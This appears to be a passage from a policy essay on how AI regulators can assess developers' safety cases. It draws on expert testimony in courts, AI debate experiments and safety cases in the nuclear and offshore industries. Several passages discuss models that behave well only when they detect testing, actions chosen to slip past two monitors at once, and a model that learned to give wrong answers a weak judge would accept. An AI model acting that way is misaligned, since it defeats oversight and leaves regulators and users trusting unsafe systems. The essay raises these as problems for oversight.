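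If expert X has already endorsed a claim, the further support from expert Y's agreement depends on how much more likely Y is to agree when the claim is true than when it is false: P(Y agrees, given that X endorses the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X endorses the claim and it is false).

If Y works independently, this ratio is also 4 and the probability rises to 94%. If Y repeats whatever X says, the ratio is 1, and ten such followers leave the probability at 80%. Y adds nothing even if he follows X only 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to follow X when X is wrong. A reviewer who runs no experiments of his own but works through X's reasoning and looks for defeaters that X missed is still useful. He is partly independent, because he might have caught a mistake.

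Credentials are another form of agreement, since the people who award a degree or a licence are vouching for the holder. They mislead when the whole profession overrates itself. For example, a professional board certified bite-mark examiners even though their method did not work. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning can do research on models but may not know whether a safety test is any good.

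The experts' interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of that gap could exist because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Knowing the experts' interests helps less when both sides have them, for example when the developer's scientist owns shares in the company and the critic's reputation depends on having warned about the company. A bias that a whole field shares, for example because exaggeration attracts funding, is much harder for a novice to see.

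Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of which expert to believe. Most people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. A juror has no chance to research a witness's past predictions, but a regulator deals with the same few developers repeatedly. It could ask both the scientist and the critic to predict how often users will report certain failures in the first three months, and compare the predictions with what happened. This works for fairly common failures but helps little with catastrophes, because a developer whose methods would miss one in every thousand dangerous models will probably have a perfect record for a long time.

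### Asking what the experts believe

*The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) proposes that courts stop asking non-experts to judge the science. Edward Cheng argues that the *Daubert* ruling requires judges and jurors to learn in a few days what takes specialists years. Manuals and workshops for judges help a little but cannot close the gap. Under his proposal, the jury would decide whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X, instead of whether the drug actually causes it.

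Unlike the old test of general acceptance, Cheng's rule concerns the expert's conclusion as well as the method, and it binds the jury. In the Bendectin lawsuit, it would have given a quick and apparently correct answer.

Cheng anticipates the complaint that courts give up their duty to find the facts when they defer to scientists. He replies that deferring to people who know more is sensible and unavoidable, and that the law already does it in places, such as malpractice suits, where jurors are supposed to judge a doctor by the medical profession's standard of care. He also denies that the rule is too conservative towards new theories. Some plaintiffs who deserved to win would clearly lose, since courts would reject a correct minority's view until that minority had persuaded its colleagues. But a court that tried to pick out the rare dissenter who is right would have to judge the science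 itself, which courts do badly.

Other critics think Cheng goes too far in abolishing the judge's screening role. Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule* objects that four Supreme Court decisions and a major revision of Rule 702 all endorse that role. This shows how far the proposal departs from current law, but not that judges screen well. The sociologist Robert Evans questions what should count as a consensus and whether lay people can reliably recognise one. He would keep a revised hearing in which the judge uses the state of expert opinion to decide who may testify and how much weight to give their testimony. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) also argues that judges should identify the consensus.

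The harder problem is deciding whose consensus counts. In a case about bite-mark evidence, someone would have to decide whether to count statisticians and other outside scientists as well as the examiners, and that decision could settle the case.

### Whose consensus on AI?

AI safety experts have no settled opinion for a regulator to adopt. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. When people arriving at a public event at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version of the question, their median fell between 40% and 60%. The difference is better evidence of who attended than of the level of risk, since these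 people had chosen to come to an event on the subject.

In a larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), only 9% of 4,260 researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Asked what worried them most, 3% named existential risk, 11% malicious use and 9% misinformation. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud. However, the survey's response rate was 7.6%, and it took place in mid-2024, when models were much weaker. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 kinds of risk. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, and the study describes the overall pattern as "dispersion rather than consensus".

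The reasons for the disagreement matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey by Severin Field, found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the same survey as finding two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Learning the arguments may make researchers more worried, or worried researchers may be more likely to read them. A regulator that counts only safety specialists as experts will hear more concern than one that counts everyone in machine learning, and the survey cannot show which group is right.

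None of these surveys covers what a regulator needs to know about a particular safety case. In O'Donovan's survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so they had less of a stake than a developer's staff, but probably few had seen the private evidence behind a frontier model's release. The people who know that evidence best mostly work for the developer. By Goldman's reasoning, the agreement of fifty employees who rely on the same tests and internal data may be little more evidence than one employee's opinion.

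Cheng's question is still useful for the parts of a safety case that rest on public research. A regulator could ask whether independent researchers accept that a model which fails a stand-in task would also fail the dangerous one. If researchers are split, the regulator should not simply go with the majority because, as Goldman points out, a smaller group can deserve more weight if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. There may be no consensus, in which case the developer cannot claim the field's support.

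### Neutral experts and opposing experts

Courts and governments have also tried to improve the argument itself, either by bringing in experts who work for neither side or by making the two sides' experts confront each other.

American federal judges can appoint their own expert but rarely do. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging, who surveyed them for the Federal Judicial Center in the early 1990s, found that only about a fifth had ever appointed one, and over half of those had done it just once. Many judges were reluctant to interfere with the two sides' control of the evidence, or realized too late that they needed an expert. When judges did appoint one, the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice, so whoever chooses the neutral expert may largely determine the result.

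The best-known example is the national science panel on silicone breast implants. Thousands of women had sued the manufacturers, claiming that the implants caused immune diseases such as lupus. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal lawsuits, appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist to the panel. Both sides submitted research and questioned the panel, and the court recorded the testimony so that judges across the country could use it. The panel reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases, and a committee of the Institute of Medicine agreed the following year, which largely ended the scientific dispute in court.

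The panel was also slow. Dow Corning, a large manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995, more than three years before the report. The plaintiffs challenged the panel's neutrality after learning that one member had taken money from a manufacturer while serving on it, but the judge refused to remove him. The panel could reach a firm conclusion because other scientists had by then published many studies of women with implants. A panel reviewing an unreleased AI model would have no such literature and would depend mainly on the developer's own tests.

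In Australia, courts often question the experts together, a practice that lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then give evidence side by side in a discussion led by the judge, and can question each other. English courts tried this in Manchester from 2010 and added it to their civil procedure rules in 2013. Judges in both countries have mostly liked it, and many say that it narrows the dispute and makes experts less partisan. Their approval is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they decide more accurately, and a forceful expert may dominate a quieter one who is right. The joint statement seems the most useful part for an AI regulator, because it would show officials which assumption the developer and its critic disagree about.

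In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court. Scientists on each side of a public dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who had relevant expertise but no stake in the outcome. The panel would rule only on questions of fact and leave policy to elected officials. A federal task force recommended an experiment in 1976, but no government ever held a full science court. The closest attempt was in Minnesota, where Governor Rudy Perpich suggested one for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. The farmers who opposed the line also wanted to argue about whether the state needed it and who should bear the risk, and the two sides never agreed on what the court would decide. Safety cases could cause the same disagreement, because the claim that a model's risk is acceptable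 combines a factual judgment with a value judgment.

### Can two opposed advisers lead a novice to the truth?

None of these procedures had a way to check whether the decisions were right. In experiments on AI debate, researchers can check the judge's decisions because they know the correct answers. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which argues for one answer while the judge asks questions.

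Some of the best results come from experiments in which the judge could not see the evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) describes one in which judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any help. A regulator facing confidential data seems to be in much the same position. An important difference is that both debaters could quote the whole story, whereas an outside critic of a safety case may not have seen the developer's files.

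Two later experiments used people who already held opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 on people with mainstream or sceptical views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological subjects and made sure that about half the judges began with a false belief about their subject.

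| Experiment | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposed advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposed advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped judges in both experiments, while a single adviser did not. Even with debate, many judges were still wrong, and in the second experiment they did only modestly better than chance. The comparison also puts single advisers at a disadvantage, because the researchers made them defend right and wrong answers about equally often. Real developers are presumably wrong less often. But when they are wrong, a one-sided argument can mislead many people. In Rahman's experiment, about half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued for the wrong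 one.

How a group reaches its decision also seems to matter. Carro and colleagues combined the judges' separate answers into a vote weighted by confidence, and group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing to accuracy. A regulator could easily copy this by having its reviewers write down their verdicts before they meet.

Debate does not stop judges from being swayed by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

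Debate has had mixed results when the less informed judge is another AI system, as it might be if a regulator used AI to review safety cases. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The critic needed a word limit because in early trials it won almost every time by writing at length.

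*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. A model proposed its own solution to a coding or logic problem, then a critic agreed or disagreed. Neither model had to defend an answer it thought was false, which makes the set-up fairer to the single adviser. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when there was a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and coding and logic problems are much easier to check than safety cases.

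The finding still suggests what a regulator could test before paying for a critic. Using the planted flaws with which it tests its own reviewers, the regulator could also check whether critics find more flaws than officials do alone, and whether the officials then verify what the critics tell them. The regulator may not need a long hearing either. In Elasky's experiments, most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

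## How do regulators in other industries judge safety cases they cannot test?

Nuclear regulators have long ruled on safety claims they cannot test. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, the British version of a French reactor design, puts the frequency of core damage, excluding earthquakes, at 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or about once in 1.4 million years of operation. By the 3/n formula, confirming this from experience would require over four million years of operation without core damage. The world's 440 or so reactors would take more than 9,000 years to accumulate that much experience, even if they all shared one design.

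Engineers calculate the figure with a method called probabilistic safety analysis. They list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often the safety systems would fail to stop each one. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, its emergency diesel generators all fail one time in 1,000, and a separate backup generator fails one time in 100. The yearly chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. The engineers then add up the results for every sequence they have thought of.

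Tests and maintenance records can support each of those three numbers. It is much harder to show that the failures are independent, or that the list of sequences is complete. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators at once.

### How British inspectors examine the number

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), sets out what British inspectors should look for. An operator should identify what it is uncertain about and compensate with cautious assumptions. If the risk is poorly understood, inspectors may concentrate on how bad an accident could be instead of how likely it is. Most of the principles are not legal requirements, and an operator can take another approach if it shows the result is equally safe.

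The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Assessment of Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2017) records how an inspector applied an earlier edition to a reactor that Hitachi-GE wanted to sell in Britain. Over about four years, the regulator examined the company's main claims, then the arguments for them, then the evidence. Early on, it found the risk analysis too poor to assess, so it raised a "regulatory issue", a published notice of a problem that could block approval. Hitachi-GE then strengthened its team and submitted a revised analysis.

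The inspector looked at every technical area of the new version but only a sample of the calculations in each. Sampling is a good way to detect careless work but is likely to miss a single fatal mistake. If 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong, an inspector who checks 100 at random has about a 65% chance of checking at least one of the wrong ones. If only one step is wrong, the chance is 10%.

The inspector also sent written questions, met the company's engineers many times and visited its offices. Where the review found weaknesses, Hitachi-GE had to recalculate the risk under different assumptions. This kind of sensitivity analysis shows how much a conclusion depends on a doubtful assumption, even if nobody knows whether the assumption is true. An AI regulator could do the same with the claim that fewer than one in a million uses end in severe failure. If one use in 10,000 is of a kind the tests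 missed, and 1% of those uses fail severely, those failures alone reach the one-in-a-million limit.

The company runs these recalculations on its own model of the reactor, so they can't reveal everything the model leaves out. The regulator can also pay for independent work. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation assessed another design, the UK HPR1000, it had outside contractors review and analyse key parts of the safety case.

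The inspector eventually accepted Hitachi-GE's analysis. The estimated risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people was about a tenth of the 1 in 100,000 per year that the regulator regards as unacceptable. It was still above 1 in 10 million, the level at which inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements. (Buhl and colleagues' example for AI uses the same 1 in 10 million for an event ten times as deadly, so it is not extreme by nuclear standards.) The approval came with eleven findings for the future operator to address.

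It also did not allow anyone to build or run the reactor. Under a British nuclear site licence, the regulator can set hold points, which are stages, such as loading the first fuel, that the operator may not begin without consent. The operator must also review the safety case at regular intervals for as long as the plant runs. An early approval therefore does not have to settle every doubt, provided the regulator is willing to stop the project later.

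### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if they already meet the numerical limits. Regulators usually express this as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that a company may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

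Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A new safety system would halve that risk over the plant's remaining 40 years. It would prevent 1,000 × 0.000005 × 40 = 0.2 deaths on average, which is worth £400,000 if preventing one death is worth £2 million. The company would have to install the system if it cost £500,000, which is only slightly more than the benefit, but could refuse if it cost £100 million.

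The duty helps a regulator that cannot verify a risk estimate, because the company must also explain which further precautions it considered and why it rejected them. An official who cannot tell whether a model fails once in a million tasks or once in 10,000 can still ask why the developer does not monitor every long task and judge whether the answer makes sense.

ALARP still requires a credible estimate of risk. If the true risk near the plant were 100 times higher, the safety system would be worth £40 million, and a company that had rejected it at £10 million would have made a serious mistake. The upper limits on risk partly protect against such mistakes. British regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 from all causes at work as unacceptable for a worker, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public exposed to the hazard.

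### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Safety cases became compulsory for British offshore oil and gas after the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, on 6 July 1988. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and found little wrong.

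Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that such inspections were too superficial to test how well a company managed safety. He wanted each operator to assess its own major hazards systematically and show that it had them under control. The assessment was meant mainly to assure the company itself that its operations were safe, and secondarily to convince the regulator. Cullen also wanted to keep some fixed rules, and he wanted the Health and Safety Executive to take over safety regulation from the energy department, which also had an interest in oil production.

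The resulting regulations took effect in 1993. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without a safety case that the regulator had accepted. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 its assessors had sent companies 13 notices of problems they had to fix before acceptance and 575 notices of problems that might prevent acceptance. In a sample of the notices, about 45% concerned engineering and 40% concerned hazard analysis. Companies' responses included installing new equipment and better protecting escape routes from fire.

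Cullen's idea that companies should write safety cases for themselves was harder to put into practice. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, over a fifth thought the regulator wrote the safety cases. Many managers complained about the paperwork.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led an independent review and reported in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

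According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), he called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", often recommending only further work. It then gave the ministry the impression that the job was finished, and did not disclose at the handover meeting how much work remained.

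The independent check failed too. The ministry had hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as its independent adviser, but QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent a poorly briefed representative to the handover meeting. It later supported signing off the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's own team had given the project to a fairly junior person without enough supervision, and accepted the result. Each organisation could take comfort from the others' involvement, although none had examined the argument properly.

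A regulator should therefore be wary of a safety case that comes with an outside reviewer's approval but no account of the review. It should ask which documents the reviewer read, which calculations they repeated, and what the developer changed as a result. It should also ask how many hazards remain unresolved. With that number, a regulator could have seen immediately that the Nimrod safety case was inadequate, without understanding aircraft fuel systems.

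Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", to remind people that the purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. The ministry rejected the new name, but British regulators studied the failure. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a list of the Nimrod safety case's shortcomings.

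### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft certification relies mainly on detailed rules, not safety cases, but it also depends on the manufacturer's analysis. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the planes then crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

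In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. Boeing also made the software far more powerful during development, and some of the FAA staff who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. In 2019, a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

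Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS malfunction in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. An AI regulator that relies on a developer's summary of its internal data could miss an unfavourable result in the same way. The regulator should at least require the developer to state in writing that it has disclosed every result that contradicts a main assumption, and should penalise false statements.

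### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case itself is at fault. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses the term narrowly, to mean an argument that a system is safe. People who set out to prove something tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook or explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson wrote in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe", so regulators should not base approval on such an argument.

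She would rather have engineers search for ways the system could cause harm. Her method looks for dangerous interactions between parts that are all working as designed. She reports that an analysis of an American missile defence system found so many ways it could launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. The result is impressive, but it comes from the method's inventor. A developer could use her method to find hazards and present the results in a safety case, so the regulator doesn't have to choose between the two.

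Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil for the Health and Safety Executive in the 1990s, replied in detail to Leveson in a review with the same title as her paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger and says that this is why British and Australian regulators challenge each safety case so rigorously. He thinks she relied too heavily on the Nimrod, and he found no support for her statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases. He also points out that fixed rules rest on the same kind of claim, that a company which follows them will be safe.

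Wilkinson's defence depends on a strong regulator. He says that offshore regulators in Britain and Australia seemed to have higher status and salaries than American ones. If a country's AI regulator has few experts, or if politicians press it to approve a valuable product, a flexible standard may be easier to bend than a fixed rule.

In an engineers' mailing list discussion headed *The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids confirmation bias because the company does not choose which information to give the regulator. Peter Ladkin (2014), a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why the private engineers who approve aircraft designs for the FAA did not suffer badly from the same bias. The 737 MAX case later suggested that people in such roles can fail to challenge a manufacturer's assumptions, though commercial pressure may explain this as well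 as bias does. The case also counts against Leveson's claim, since the failure occurred under required processes.

Leveson's objection still seems right about documents that only one side has examined. Requiring the developer to list the strongest evidence against its own argument would help a little, but an outside critic would help more.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The regulator's 1995 evaluation tried to measure the effect offshore. It compared expected deaths before and after the planned improvements at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures. The expected total fell from 4 deaths a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. Complying with the regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 to £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995.

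These are the companies' own calculations of what the improvements would do, not counts of deaths. The regulator also warned that the safety case regulations were probably not the only cause, since companies had begun to improve their platforms straight after the disaster. Of 21 companies in a survey of managers, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others gave more credit to the Cullen report.

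Later studies had the same difficulty. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Views were mixed on whether safety cases improved company culture. A study for the Health and Safety Executive tried to measure the benefit of independent verification offshore, but could not separate it from other influences and had to rely on interviews instead.

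Accident statistics are unlikely to show soon whether the new law works. If a disaster like Piper Alpha happened once in 20 years on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the next 20 years, even if the law had no effect.

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three study safety cases, which makes the admission more credible. They note that most published support comes from interviews and accounts of individual projects, and that a safety case takes money and attention from other safety work, so it could do harm even if the document is good. Hardly any safety method has better evidence, so they don't conclude that safety cases fail. They suggest studying how engineers use safety cases in practice and comparing them with rival methods.

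An AI regulator therefore cannot justify safety cases by a proven record in other industries. A better justification is that they make a developer state its reasoning in a form that others can challenge, though this helps only if someone does challenge it.

### Does the comparison with engineering hold for AI?

Some AI safety researchers think engineering is the wrong comparison altogether. Unlike a reactor, an AI model might deceive its inspectors by behaving well only when it detects a test, and people who want to misuse it will look for gaps in its safeguards. Engineers can test an aircraft's many parts separately, but the main danger in an AI system may lie inside a single model.

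This objection applies most strongly to the calculations. If two monitoring systems each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same dangerous action once in 10,000 times. But a model or a person who can work out which actions get past both will choose those actions, and may succeed every time. Nuclear regulators avoid part of this problem by judging security and safety under different sets of principles. Feakins and colleagues, who favour using safety engineering for AI, acknowledge that security arguments differ significantly from safety arguments.

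AI safety arguments are also weaker because the models lack an operating history. A reactor analysis can use decades of records on pumps and valves, but a developer may replace its model after a few months. Habli and colleagues describe a British military guideline that calls for more evidence and more independent review when a problem or solution is newer. By that standard, regulators should examine frontier models more closely than most reactors. A long record would not remove the danger, though, because the Nimrod's decades of flying made people careless about its safety case.

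Feakins and colleagues reply that developers borrowed the safety case because it had worked in dangerous industries, so they should use it as those industries do, from when they choose training methods until they withdraw the model. This is a good answer to developers who write a safety case just before release, but it does not solve the problem of a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

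Nuclear inspectors' procedures apply to AI much better than their calculations do. If it has the legal power, an AI regulator can check a sample of the argument, commission independent analysis and refuse to continue until the developer fixes a serious gap, whether or not the system is trying to pass the test.

Hold points would need more care with AI. A new reactor at very low power contains far less of the radioactive material that makes an accident dangerous, so an early failure does limited harm. An AI model has the same abilities whether it is released to 1,000 users or a million. The smaller release still limits how many people can misuse it and lets the developer look for ordinary failures. But a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of close monitoring may pass every stage until the developer relaxes that monitoring.

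## What can AI regulators demand, and what happens when they reject an argument?

A British nuclear inspector who rejects a safety case can keep the reactor from starting, because the operator has to show that it is safe. Most AI regulators cannot do the same, so a developer may be free to release a model even if the regulator finds its safety argument unconvincing. The effect of a rejection depends on who has the burden of proof, which is the duty to persuade the decision-maker, because that party loses when the evidence is insufficient.

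In injury lawsuits, the person who sues normally has the burden of proof, so strict screening of evidence protects the company. If a law instead makes the company prove safety before selling a product, the same strictness keeps the product off the market.

### One standard of evidence, two results

Suppose two countries judge evidence equally strictly, and the developer from the running example wants to release its model in both. In the first country, the developer must show that fewer than one in a million uses will end in severe failure. Officials reject its argument that the tests resemble real use, because nobody outside the company has checked it, and they disregard the private data. The remaining evidence is 1,000 clean runs, which are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, so the developer has not met its burden and cannot release the model.

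In the second country, the developer can release the model unless the regulator shows that it is dangerous. The developer doesn't need evidence of safety, so rejecting its evidence doesn't block the release. Suppose an outside team runs the model on 500 very long tasks and sees two severe failures. Even if only 1% of real tasks are that long, that would mean about 40 severe failures per million uses. The developer replies that the team's method is new, that no journal has published it, and that nobody knows how often its graders mistake a harmless error for a severe one. An official who applied the Daubert criteria strictly might exclude the team's results, and the release would go ahead.

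The standard of proof, meaning how sure the decision-maker has to be, also matters. If officials conclude that there is a 20% chance the model is dangerous, the developer wins in both countries under a "more likely than not" standard. A country that wants to stop releases at that level of risk must also require more certainty that the model is safe, say 95%.

American product law has examples of both arrangements. Under a 2009 law, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that selling it would be appropriate for the protection of public health. The FDA refused more than a million applications for flavoured e-cigarette products, mostly because it found the evidence insufficient. Some companies sued, arguing that the agency had changed what evidence it required, and in 2025 the Supreme Court largely rejected that argument. The dispute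 had lasted more than three years. An AI regulator could avoid some disputes like this by saying in advance what evidence it will accept.

For asbestos, the burden of proof was on the regulator. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work. The law required it to show that the risk was unreasonable and that no less burdensome rule would be adequate. In 1991 an appeals court threw out most of the ban, mainly because the agency had not properly compared the alternatives. The EPA did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use in the United States until 2024, eight years after Congress changed the law. Putting the burden on companies has drawbacks too, since some of the rejected e-cigarettes might have helped people stop smoking.

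### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator more power over frontier models than the American and British arrangements do. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model and to assess and reduce its risks. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has the burden of proof on that narrow question, because Article 52 requires the European Commission to reject an argument that is not sufficiently substantiated.

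However, the developer can release the model without the Commission's approval. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures, including withdrawing the model from the market (Article 93). If a developer refuses or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

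In the running example, the AI Office could therefore demand the internal data that the developer will not publish. It would have more difficulty with the claim that the tests resemble real use. If officials merely doubted the claim, the model would stay on sale while they investigated. To make the developer reduce a systemic risk under Article 93, the Office would need evidence of danger, in the form of an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". It could also argue that the developer had broken its duty to assess the risks properly.

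Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter must send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable, normally by the time they release it. Martino Lena objects that the Code lets developers decide how much justification is adequate. Her example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused dangerous tasks in tests of what it could do. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming that the model had the ability and declined to use it. This was cautious, but it involved a judgment about which mistake to prefer, and OpenAI's system card did not distinguish that judgment from a purely technical decision.

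Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, and require developers to explain each choice. She would not have regulators set the standard for a good explanation. This seems hard to sustain, because the Office will begin to set a standard the first time it penalises a developer for an inadequate explanation. The list would still be useful, since officials could compare how different developers handled the same choice.

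### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement it, says the law leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies some power to verify developers' claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI considers the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules.

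Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It can redact trade secrets, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. It must also say how much it used outside evaluators. An earlier draft would have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

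The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The large developers the law covers have annual revenues above $500 million.

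The burden of proof is therefore on the state. The developer in the running example could publish its claim of fewer than one severe failure in a million uses, and the attorney general would have to show that the claim concerned catastrophic risk and was false or misleading. A claim that goes far beyond its evidence may still be true, and the developer could say that its internal data made the claim reasonable. A lawsuit would at least let the state's lawyers demand that data.

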